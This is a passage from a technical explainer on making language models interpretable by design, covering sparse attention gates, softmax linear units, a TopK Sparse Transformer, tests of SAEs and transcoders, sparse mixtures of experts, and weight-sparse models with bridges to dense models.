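and adjust λ as they go. While the loss is below τ, λ falls, so closing gates becomes more worthwhile. When the loss rises above τ, λ grows and training concentrates on repairing the predictions. This spares the researchers from guessing how strong the penalty should be. When the loss of one model suddenly jumped in the middle of training, the pressure on the gates eased until the model had recovered.

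They applied the method to GPT-2 and OLMo-7B:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Loss before, in nats | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit τ, in nats | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

In a text of 64 tokens, a head can connect 2,080 pairs of positions, and 0.22 per cent of them is about five, so most tokens receive nothing through a given head.

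The limits allow a small increase in loss, although Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original pretraining loss. A rise of 0.04 nats means that OLMo-7B gives correct tokens about 4 per cent less probability. The sparse models also received a lot of extra training, so the figures don't show how much making a model more interpretable raises its loss at equal compute. A third experiment is fairer in this respect because the researchers trained a sparse and a dense version of Llama-3.2-1B on the same 5 billion tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4 per cent of its connections, had a comparable loss and was equally good at retrieving facts from long texts.

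### Smaller circuits in a different model

To measure the effect on circuits, Draye and colleagues counted the components needed to reproduce 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer. One task was to continue a repeated string of letters, which induction heads can do. The circuit for this task had 61 heads in GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version, and most of those 9 showed a clean induction pattern. The researchers also tested indirect object identification, completing years, and, with OLMo, filling in a function's documentation. On these tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

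Attribution graphs also became simpler. The sparse GPT-2 needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 per cent of an edge between two features. A closed gate has exactly zero effect, so the researchers could skip most of the calculation and analyse a graph in minutes instead of hours. In the example about opposites, the same five heads carry 80 per cent of the effect of "large" on "small", compared with more than forty heads in ordinary GPT-2.

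However, the smaller circuits may not describe the original model. The most important heads in the sparse and the dense GPT-2 overlapped by only 40 to 50 per cent. Single connections overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, not much more than the 2 to 5 per cent for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues regard reorganising the computation into something simpler as the purpose of the method. But someone who wants to know how GPT-2 itself finds an indirect object can't rely on the circuit found in the sparse version. The method is most useful to a developer who is willing to deploy the retrained model in place of the original.

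Much of the model also stays entangled. The gates limit which positions exchange information, but a head that connects only two tokens can still pass on a mixture of many features. The MLPs keep their polysemantic neurons, nearly all weights remain nonzero, and features still overlap in the residual stream. To read the features in their sparse GPT-2, Draye and colleagues had to train a cross-layer transcoder, which introduces reconstruction errors, as it would in any other model. They suggest combining sparse attention with sparse weights or with methods that limit superposition. It is unknown whether a model trained with the gates from the beginning would develop simpler circuits than one given them after pretraining.

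### What only pretrained models offer

Despite these difficulties, many of the behaviours that people most want explained exist only in large pretrained models. For instance, Gemma 3 27B produces expressions of distress when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to unsolvable arithmetic puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced this behaviour, which other researchers had found, to a set of neurons and kept those that activated most strongly on text about distress or apology. Neither a network trained on modular addition nor a small model trained on children's stories has this behaviour.

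Pretrained models also let researchers build on each other's work. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer* with examples from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and attribution graphs, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Errors are easier to find when many groups study the same weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski could test 13 transcoders because others had published them. By contrast, someone who trains a purpose-built model usually has to build the tools for studying it and get other researchers interested in it.

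This advantage depends on open weights. Outside researchers cannot repeat the work of Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights. The tools are also least suited to the strongest open models. Most of these are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many separate MLPs and have far more neurons than dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, and they consider that size impractical for mixtures of experts. However, in one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons matched 20 per cent of the two-word phrases, compared with almost none in dense models. Its developers used only a few MLPs per token to save compute, but this also seems to give the neurons narrower meanings.

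## Letting only a few neurons fire

Neurons may have narrower meanings when a model uses fewer of them at a time, so a developer can limit how many are active from the first training step. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early attempt, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues is much stricter, allowing only 8 of a layer's 8,192 MLP neurons to be active on any token.

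### Softmax linear units

SoLU replaces the usual nonlinear function of an MLP with one that makes the neurons of a layer compete. If x is the list of their inputs, their activations are

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) get activations of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), because softmax gives nearly all the weight to the large inputs. A feature that drives a single neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps almost its full strength. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. Training therefore favours giving a feature its own neuron.

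In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret. But models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a layer normalisation right after SoLU. They trained such models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion weights. Each performed as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent.

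In a blind test at each of five model sizes, evaluators examined 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated it, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. At sizes up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the shares were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance with only 60 neurons from each model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU was not responsible for the whole gain.

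The extra layer normalisation also let the model keep some features that were spread over many neurons. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, so it turns both (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1). It can therefore restore the size of a feature that SoLU shrank for being spread out, as long as no strong single-neuron feature is active at the same time.

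Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that the neuron's weak activations were much more often unrelated to these words after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blind, but its result would explain why the normalisation restored the model's performance. Elhage and colleagues treat the episode as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues conclude that training may still favour overlapping features when only one part of a network is restricted, and see this as a reason to restrict the whole network, for instance with sparse weights.

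The blind test used only strong activations, so it could not detect the hidden features. Elhage and colleagues later wrote in a note added to their paper that they had become more pessimistic about this measure, especially for designs that push strong activations towards a single meaning.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers used an SAE to extract features from a one-layer transformer instead. They had found that sparse activations alone did not prevent polysemantic neurons.

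The training objective can favour polysemantic neurons even when nothing overlaps. Suppose a model has one neuron available for two equally common features. The first is always followed by the token X and the second by the token Y. When the neuron is inactive, the model has to guess among 1,000 tokens. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the loss is 0 nats after that feature and 6.9 after the other, or 3.45 on average. If it responds to both, the model can give X and Y a probability of one half each, which reduces the average loss to 0.69 nats.

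### Eight neurons out of 8,192

This argument is weaker when a model has many neurons to spare. The Sparse Transformer therefore combines sparse activations with very wide layers. It has five layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

TopK sets all but the K largest activations to zero, whereas SoLU only shrinks the weaker ones, so a later normalisation can enlarge them again. A TopK layer has nearly the same formula as a transcoder, but it is part of the model rather than an approximation of one of its layers.

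A layer has M × 256 neurons, where M is the width multiplier. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (M = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and five levels of sparsity (K = 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Very wide, sparse layers tend to contain dead neurons, which are almost never active. To reduce their number, the researchers gave dead neurons new random weights every 1,000 training steps.

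They chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8 for their other experiments. It was the sparsest one with an acceptable share of dead neurons, 3.5 per cent. With M = 64 and K = 8, the share was 22.9 per cent.

### What the restriction costs

A simple formula summarises the loss of the 35 models, in nats:

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls when a layer has more neurons or when more of them may be active. For M = 32, the factor for width is 32^−0.038 = 0.877. The predicted losses are then

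K = 64: 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.940 ≈ 1.40

K = 8: 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969 ≈ 1.44

Going from 64 active neurons to 8 thus costs about 0.04 nats. To offset this, a developer would have to widen the layer by a factor of

8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

These estimates are rough. The formula explains 94 per cent of the variation in loss, but the model with M = 32 and K = 8 had a measured loss of 1.466 nats, 0.025 above the prediction. That error is more than half the increase in loss that the formula attributes to the restriction. Using the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives widening factors from about 1.9 to 3.0. Widening an M = 32 model by a factor of 2.3 would also give M = 74, which is wider than any model in the grid, and dead neurons were already common at M = 64.

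The factor of 2.3 also compares two sparse models, and the gap to a dense model is larger. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer (M = 4) reached the same loss as the Sparse Transformer with 8,192, so the sparse model needs eight times as many MLP neurons and weights to predict equally well.

The difference in compute is smaller because the second half of the sparse MLP processes only eight neurons. The first half still has to calculate the input of every neuron to find the eight largest. For each token, the dense MLP needs about 524,000 multiplications and the sparse one about 2.1 million, four times as many. This count leaves out the backward pass of training and attention, which is the same in both models.

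### How readable the neurons are

Korznikov and colleagues drew 100 random neurons from each of four models and scored their interpretability automatically, using GPT-4o-mini to write and apply a description of each neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
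| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Extra width alone makes neurons somewhat easier to describe, but most of the gain comes from limiting how many neurons fire. Comparing the models at equal loss also rules out the explanation that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe only because it has learned less.

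The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", another to the lesson a character learns at the end of a story, and a third to "listen" in sentences where someone does not listen.

The weaker activations are worth checking because of what happened with SoLU. One of the 20 neurons responds to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". But at about a tenth of its maximum activation, it also responds to "that" in "one day she heard that" and "it" in "it was foolish to throw the telephone away". The neuron may respond to a wider property, such as a turn in the story, or it may have a second meaning. Either possibility would barely affect the score, which depends mostly on strong activations.

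A description of every neuron might still miss part of what the layer represents, because later layers could respond to particular combinations of neurons. The layer's output is a sum of up to eight neurons' vectors, and there are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose eight neurons from 8,192. The restriction also applies only to the MLPs, so features can still overlap in the attention heads and the residual stream.

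Codebook Features, a 2024 method described in Gao and colleagues' survey of interpretable architectures, also limits the stream. It replaces a model's hidden states with sums of a few vectors from a learned list. Its developers tested it on fairly small models and a limited set of tasks.

### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked the MLP neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit, keeping all other MLP neurons at zero. The circuit reached 95 per cent of the original probability with eleven neurons.

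The circuit is easy to follow. Neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to the character's name and hunger. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs in general and "eat" in particular. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

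They repeated the search for 15 other prompts, with a limit of 50 neurons. Of the 16 circuits, 15 reached the 95 per cent target, with a median of 12 neurons. Five examples show how much the results varied. The last column is the completeness ratio, for which lower is better:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed | Share left without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| better | 10 | 0.04 |
| eat | 11 | 0.20 |
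| table | 19 | 0.01 |
| door | 49 | 0.02 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.91 |

For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons can produce "mirror" almost as reliably as the whole model. But the model would do nearly as well without them, because other components produce the same answer. An explanation based on these three neurons would leave out those other components.

The circuit for "eat" uses a dozen of the model's 40,960 neurons, but most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and setting those to zero changes nothing. With eight active neurons per token in each of five layers, a ten-token prompt has at most 400 nonzero activations, so the circuit is a few per cent of what is active.

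As a control, removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" practically unchanged, but nearly all of them would have been inactive anyway. Choosing randomly among the active neurons would have been a harder test.

Korznikov and colleagues did not search for circuits in a dense model of equal loss, so it is also unclear how much sparsity shrinks the circuits. Arora and colleagues found fairly small neuron circuits in an ordinary Llama model, so a dense baseline might do better than expected. The attention heads worked normally in all these tests, and the researchers chose prompts on which the model gave the answer a probability of at least 80 per cent. Less certain predictions may involve more neurons.

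### Testing SAEs and transcoders on known neurons

Because the Sparse Transformer's neurons are known, researchers can use it to test methods meant for pretrained models. An SAE assumes that its input is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, and the output of the Sparse Transformer's MLP is exactly that. Each vector is what one neuron writes to the residual stream, so a perfect SAE would return these vectors.

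Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. They gave both a dictionary of 8,192 features, of which 8 could be active at once, to match the real layer. For every true vector, they found the most similar dictionary vector, then averaged the cosine similarities. An average of 1 would mean perfect recovery.

| | Reconstruction error | Similarity to the true vectors |
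|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE reconstructed over 96 per cent of the variance, but its vectors were, on average, not very similar to the real ones. With 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest one to each real vector would have an average similarity of about 0.24, because there are so many candidates. As with the SAEs trained on artificial data, good reconstruction is poor evidence that the SAE has found the true units.

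The transcoder's task seems harder because it must predict the layer's output from the layer's input, while the SAE receives the output itself. But this task also gives the transcoder more information about the neurons. To reproduce the layer's output on many inputs, it has to learn when each neuron becomes active, and a convenient but false set of vectors makes that harder. Its features also matched what the neurons detect, though less closely, with a similarity of 0.564.

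One objection is that the transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 4 and 16 active features and with two other sparsity rules, using three random seeds each. In every case, the transcoder's similarity to the true output vectors was at least 1.5 times the SAE's. These variants still consist of a wide layer with few active units, a form that suits the Sparse Transformer better than it suits a dense MLP.

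The result is a good reason to prefer transcoders to SAEs for finding the units of an MLP, but it does not show that transcoders recover the units of a pretrained model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features in pretrained models depend on the random seed, and a dense MLP may have no small set of active units to recover. Even under these favourable conditions, the average similarity was 0.709, so many neurons were identified only approximately.

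### Compressing the sparse layer into a dense one

Researchers can also use the Sparse Transformer to see how a readable layer becomes unreadable. According to the theory of superposition, a dense layer behaves like a compressed version of a much wider sparse layer. Korznikov and colleagues created this situation by distillation, training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the outputs of the 8,192-neuron middle layer. The copy had a reconstruction error of 0.078.

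To find which dense neurons corresponded to each sparse neuron, they measured the average activation of every dense neuron on the tokens where the sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of what a single dense neuron responded to. In one dense neuron, the four strongest contributions came from sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". These sparse neurons promote unrelated continuations, such as parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

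The figure of 150 follows mostly from the figure of 20. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons involves 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, then each dense neuron is involved with 160 sparse neurons on average. The informative result is that a sparse neuron involves 20 dense neurons rather than several hundred. A feature in a dense layer may therefore be located in a fairly small group of neurons, even though each of them also helps represent many other features.

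A polysemantic neuron's weights are also, to a considerable extent, a blend of the weights of simpler neurons. The researchers averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons behind a dense neuron, giving more weight to those that contributed more, and compared the result with the dense neuron's actual weights. The cosine similarity was around 0.60, versus 0.15 when they shuffled the assignments.

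Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons often active together end up in similar groups of dense neurons. This is less convincing, because the measurement partly guarantees it. If two sparse neurons are active on many of the same tokens, their averages include many of the same dense activations and will resemble each other whatever the dense layer has learned.

In distillation, the dense layer learned only to copy a layer whose features already had their own neurons, whereas a model in pretraining develops its features and their overlap together. The experiment therefore shows how compression affects a given set of features, but a dense model trained directly on the same stories might have learned different ones.

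All these results come from very simple text. The Sparse Transformer's neurons represent turns of phrase, characters' states and the conventions of children's stories, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this size can't do abstract reasoning or hold most knowledge of the world. The model was also trained with only one random seed, so we don't know whether another run would produce the same neurons or different ones that are equally readable. SoLU's gains shrank in the largest model, so the high score on TinyStories may not carry over to a large model trained on broad text.

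### Selecting neurons without computing them all

A larger sparse model would take a lot of compute if it calculated every neuron's input before discarding nearly all of them. A mixture of experts avoids this by using a small network, called the router, to choose a few of the separate MLPs, or experts, before running any of them. Korznikov and colleagues note that such models routinely have 8 to 64 times the MLP width of a dense model without a proportional rise in compute, so they suggest that very sparse models may not have to predict worse. However, ordinary experts can still have polysemantic neurons, and Gao and colleagues warn that routing can complicate training.

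Two designs adapt the idea to make models easier to interpret. MoE-X, which Xingyi Yang and colleagues published in 2025, uses ReLU inside the experts, so many neurons output exactly zero. Its router favours the experts expected to have the sparsest activations. Yang and colleagues tested it on chess games and text, and reported lower perplexity than GPT-2 and better interpretability than SAEs. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss in nats, so a loss of 2.9 nats is a perplexity of about 18.

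Monet, by Jungwoo Park and colleagues, divides each layer much further, into 262,144 experts. To keep this practical, every expert combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves. Park and colleagues reported benchmark results close to those of dense models with the same total number of weights. They could also remove the experts associated with one subject or programming language while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

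These comparisons suggest that the loss in performance is small, but they do not measure it at equal compute. Mixtures of experts usually outperform dense models trained with the same compute, so a readable mixture could match a dense model and still perform worse than an ordinary mixture. A fair test would compare all three kinds of model at equal compute.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, ran such a test on a related design in which every expert is a single neuron. For an input z, the layer computes

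Σ gᵢ wᵢ_out (wᵢ_in · z)

over the selected neurons, eight in each of several parallel groups. The neurons apply no nonlinear function, and the weight gᵢ comes from the router. To choose among a million neurons, the router calculates two lists of 1,000 scores and identifies each neuron with one pair of scores, so its work grows only with the square root of the number of neurons. In the largest models, less than 0.1 per cent of the MLP weights are active on a token.

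Schug trained the models on a broad text corpus at four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and compared this layer with two dense designs and two mixtures of experts. The largest models had about 4 billion weights. At every budget, the new layer had lower perplexity than the dense designs and was competitive with the other mixtures. Its interpretability therefore required almost no extra arithmetic compared with the other mixtures, and the layer needed less arithmetic than the dense designs to reach the same perplexity. Training may still take longer, because current chips are much better at dense calculations than at fetching a few scattered neurons.

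Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons made predictions worse. At the highest budget, perplexity was 18.2 without one and 21.1 with ReLU, a difference of 0.15 nats. The layer is nonlinear even without ReLU, because the router selects different neurons for different inputs. Once the neurons are selected, the layer is a matrix, which makes it easier to analyse mathematically. Barez and colleagues describe a related approach, the sparse mixture of linear transforms, in which the units of explanation are operations such as "add 3" rather than features.

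A neuron in the Sparse Transformer is active because its own input is large, so the passages that activate it show what it detects. In Schug's layer, the router separately selects which neurons are active, so a neuron's meaning depends on both the router and the neuron's input vector. Schug therefore interprets whole sets of selected neurons. The weights gᵢ completely determine what the layer does to a token, so it processes two tokens similarly if their weights are similar.

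For this part of the study, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories, recorded the lists for unseen stories, and looked up the nearest matches for each token of a new sentence. In the third layer, the matches for "dog" included tokens for other animals, and those for the name "Max" were mostly other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no obvious connection to the word.

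Schug also tested whether the selected neurons affect the model's predictions about simple facts. For example, the model might predict "slow" after "The turtle was". Schug replaced the weights gᵢ with those from a sentence about a different noun and measured how far the prediction moved towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and it was stronger at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the association as soon as it processes the noun. Replacing the weights in all four layers had a much larger effect than replacing them in any single layer, so no one set of neurons stores the fact.

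These experiments show that the sets of neurons have some recognisable structure and influence the output. But Schug did not score individual neurons or apply the same analysis to a dense model. Nearby activations in an ordinary MLP might also group animals together and names together, so it is unclear whether this form of sparsity makes a model easier to understand.

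## Training with most weights set to zero

The Sparse Transformer limits how many neurons fire, but each active neuron still reads from and writes to all 256 dimensions of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restrict the connections instead. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to just a few dimensions of the stream, which they call channels. Spreading a concept over many neurons or channels would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training discourages it.

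In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls a model circuit sparse when most of its features are not connected to one another. If the features are neurons and channels, setting most weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity. The Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues also aim for circuit sparsity, but a weight of exactly zero leaves no small connection that might still matter.

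### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 channels, and otherwise resemble GPT-2. They were trained on Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python.

At every training step, the optimiser updates all the weights as usual. The training program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. If a matrix may keep two weights and the update yields 0.9, −0.05, −0.4 and 0.02, the result is 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. A weight set to zero still receives gradient updates, so it can return later if its absolute value exceeds that of a weight that was kept. Training therefore determines which connections the model uses as well as their strengths.

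The model starts out dense. The share of nonzero weights falls steadily during the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models, and then stays at its target. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the number of dead neurons. Activations are also mildly sparse, with at most a quarter of them nonzero at each point. One part of the model stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. The table is easy to understand, and it saves the sparse weights from having to store that information.

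### Pruning the model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to test whether the remaining connections form readable circuits. In each, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it must close a string with the matching quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set and with `+=` if it holds a string.

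For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that can do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels of an attention head's queries, keys or values, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are nonzero weights. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

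Each node i has a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the node belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. If xᵢ is the node's activation and x̄ᵢ is its average over the training text, the rest of the model receives

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

The same mask applies to every prompt and every position. An optimiser adjusts the masks to minimise

L_task + c · k

where k is the number of nodes in the circuit and c determines how much each extra node counts. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve. At the end they choose k so that the circuit's loss on the task is 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the correct token.

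Gao and colleagues searched by trial and error, running 256 pruning jobs with different settings for every combination of model and task. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's logits to fit the task better, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

### How much smaller the circuits are

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. The sparse model could still perform a task when every node outside the task's circuit was replaced with its average, but its performance collapsed when only the circuit's nodes were replaced. These tests indicate that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task.

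The factor of 16 depends partly on how Gao and colleagues measure circuit size. They count edges, but their method removes whole nodes. In a dense model, nearly every weight between two remaining nodes is nonzero and counts as an edge, even if it contributes nothing. Ten neurons that each read from the same ten channels would have 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps 15 in a sparse one. Gao and colleagues would prefer to prune edges directly, which would make the comparison fairer.

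They then varied the models' size and sparsity. The effects on loss and on circuits do not always go in the same direction:

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number | Higher | Smaller |
| Larger total number, same number nonzero | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Generally larger |

Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improves both measures. The same number of connections can then go in more places, and each neuron has fewer of them. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The last row is also a reason for caution, because it suggests that circuits tend to grow as a model of the same design learns more.

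### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model reads an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, either `("` or `('`, and later has to produce the matching `")` or `')`:

- The embedding marks the two opening tokens in separate channels of the stream.
- In the first MLP, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
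- In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
- A positive result raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises that of `')`.

For example, suppose the type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the opening mark. If the value is zero at all other tokens, the head writes +0.9 or −0.9, so the sign is correct even though the attention is imperfect.

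The query seemed to be constant, so Gao and colleagues tested fixing it at one value on ordinary code, across the whole training distribution. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147 nats. A constant query therefore explains most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The others presumably serve different purposes. The head's output channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. This holds even on code unrelated to the task. The researchers chose this node as a good example, though, and say that other nodes are less monosemantic.

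### Counting brackets by averaging

In the bracket task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found doesn't count in the usual sense:

- The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, which an attention head adds up into one value.
- This head attends equally to all tokens, so its output is the average of the value over the text so far. The researchers interpret this average as the nesting depth.
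- A second head uses the depth as its query. The head has an attention sink, an extra constant in the softmax that absorbs attention when no token matches well. Only a large enough depth overcomes the sink, and the head then raises the logit of `]]`.

The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. It is 0.10 with two opening brackets among 20 tokens, and 0.05 with one. If the threshold is 0.07, the model answers correctly in both cases. But two brackets among 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

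The intact sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and its errors varied with the size of the depth channel. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. This is stronger evidence than the pruning result because they predicted errors on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is consistent with them taking an average too, but a model could fail on long lists for many reasons, so the failure doesn't establish that the dense and sparse models use the same circuit.

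This explanation is also less complete than the one for strings. The researchers simplified the circuit by removing redundant parts by hand and strengthening others to compensate, and they acknowledge that this can hide superposition. The simplified account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

Gao and colleagues worked out a third circuit only partially. It tracks that a variable called `current` holds a set. One head copies the variable's name to the token `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head finds a token with that name attached and copies its type. These steps resemble those of an induction head. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to work out, and they were chosen because they looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

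### Why sparse training takes so much compute

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as a dense model of comparable ability. The zeros save little work on modern AI chips because most of the chips' speed comes from units that multiply large, complete blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip.

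Top-k selection scatters the nonzero weights irregularly over each matrix. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights, and the fast units would multiply the roughly 32,700 zeros as well. The chip's slower units can skip the zeros, and Gao and colleagues found them faster when under 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero. Some chips support a compromise in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this can at most double the speed.

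During training, any zero weight may become nonzero at the next step, so the optimiser needs a gradient and running averages for every weight. Even a chip designed for sparse models could not make them as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to bring each scattered weight to the right place. Better training methods could still reduce the compute needed. For example, many neurons die during training, and the search for good connections is probably far from optimal.

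Training with most weights set to zero takes much more compute than limiting activations. The Sparse Transformer needed about four times the MLP multiplications of a dense model with equal loss, although that count ignores how efficiently a chip performs them. In the post on kinds of sparsity, Gao writes that he accepts the downside of having to train a new model because the circuits are so clean.

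### Bridges to an existing dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways to reduce the compute required: developing more efficient training methods, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. For the second, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model to imitate a particular dense model layer by layer.

They place a bridge before every attention module and every MLP. Each bridge i has an encoder fᵢ, which turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder gᵢ, which turns them back. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the two models' activations at that point. Training penalises the translation errors

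|fᵢ(dᵢ) − sᵢ|² and |gᵢ(sᵢ) − dᵢ|²

each relative to the size of the activations. Accurate translation alone would not make the models compute alike, so the researchers also run hybrids. One hybrid follows the dense model up to bridge i and the sparse model from there on, and another does the opposite. Training pushes the predictions of both towards those of the dense model. The measure of disagreement is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In principle the models should be interchangeable at any combination of layers, but training covers only hybrids with a single switch.

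Gao and colleagues tested this on a dense and a sparse model with four layers each. They gave both models a double-quoted string and set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string. The bridge converted this edit into a change in the dense model's activations. The probability that the dense model assigned to a single quotation mark then rose steeply.

The other test used code ending in `return True`, where a new line should come next, and code ending in `while True`, where a colon should come next. The sparse model has a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. Moving the channel's value towards its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker.

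These experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model can have a usable counterpart in the dense one, but they don't show that the dense model computes the quote type the same way. Changing the right direction would alter the answer however the model computed it. The researchers also picked one node by hand for each task. They suggest training bridges only on text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception or refusal, because covering everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute.

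### A replication that questions the circuits

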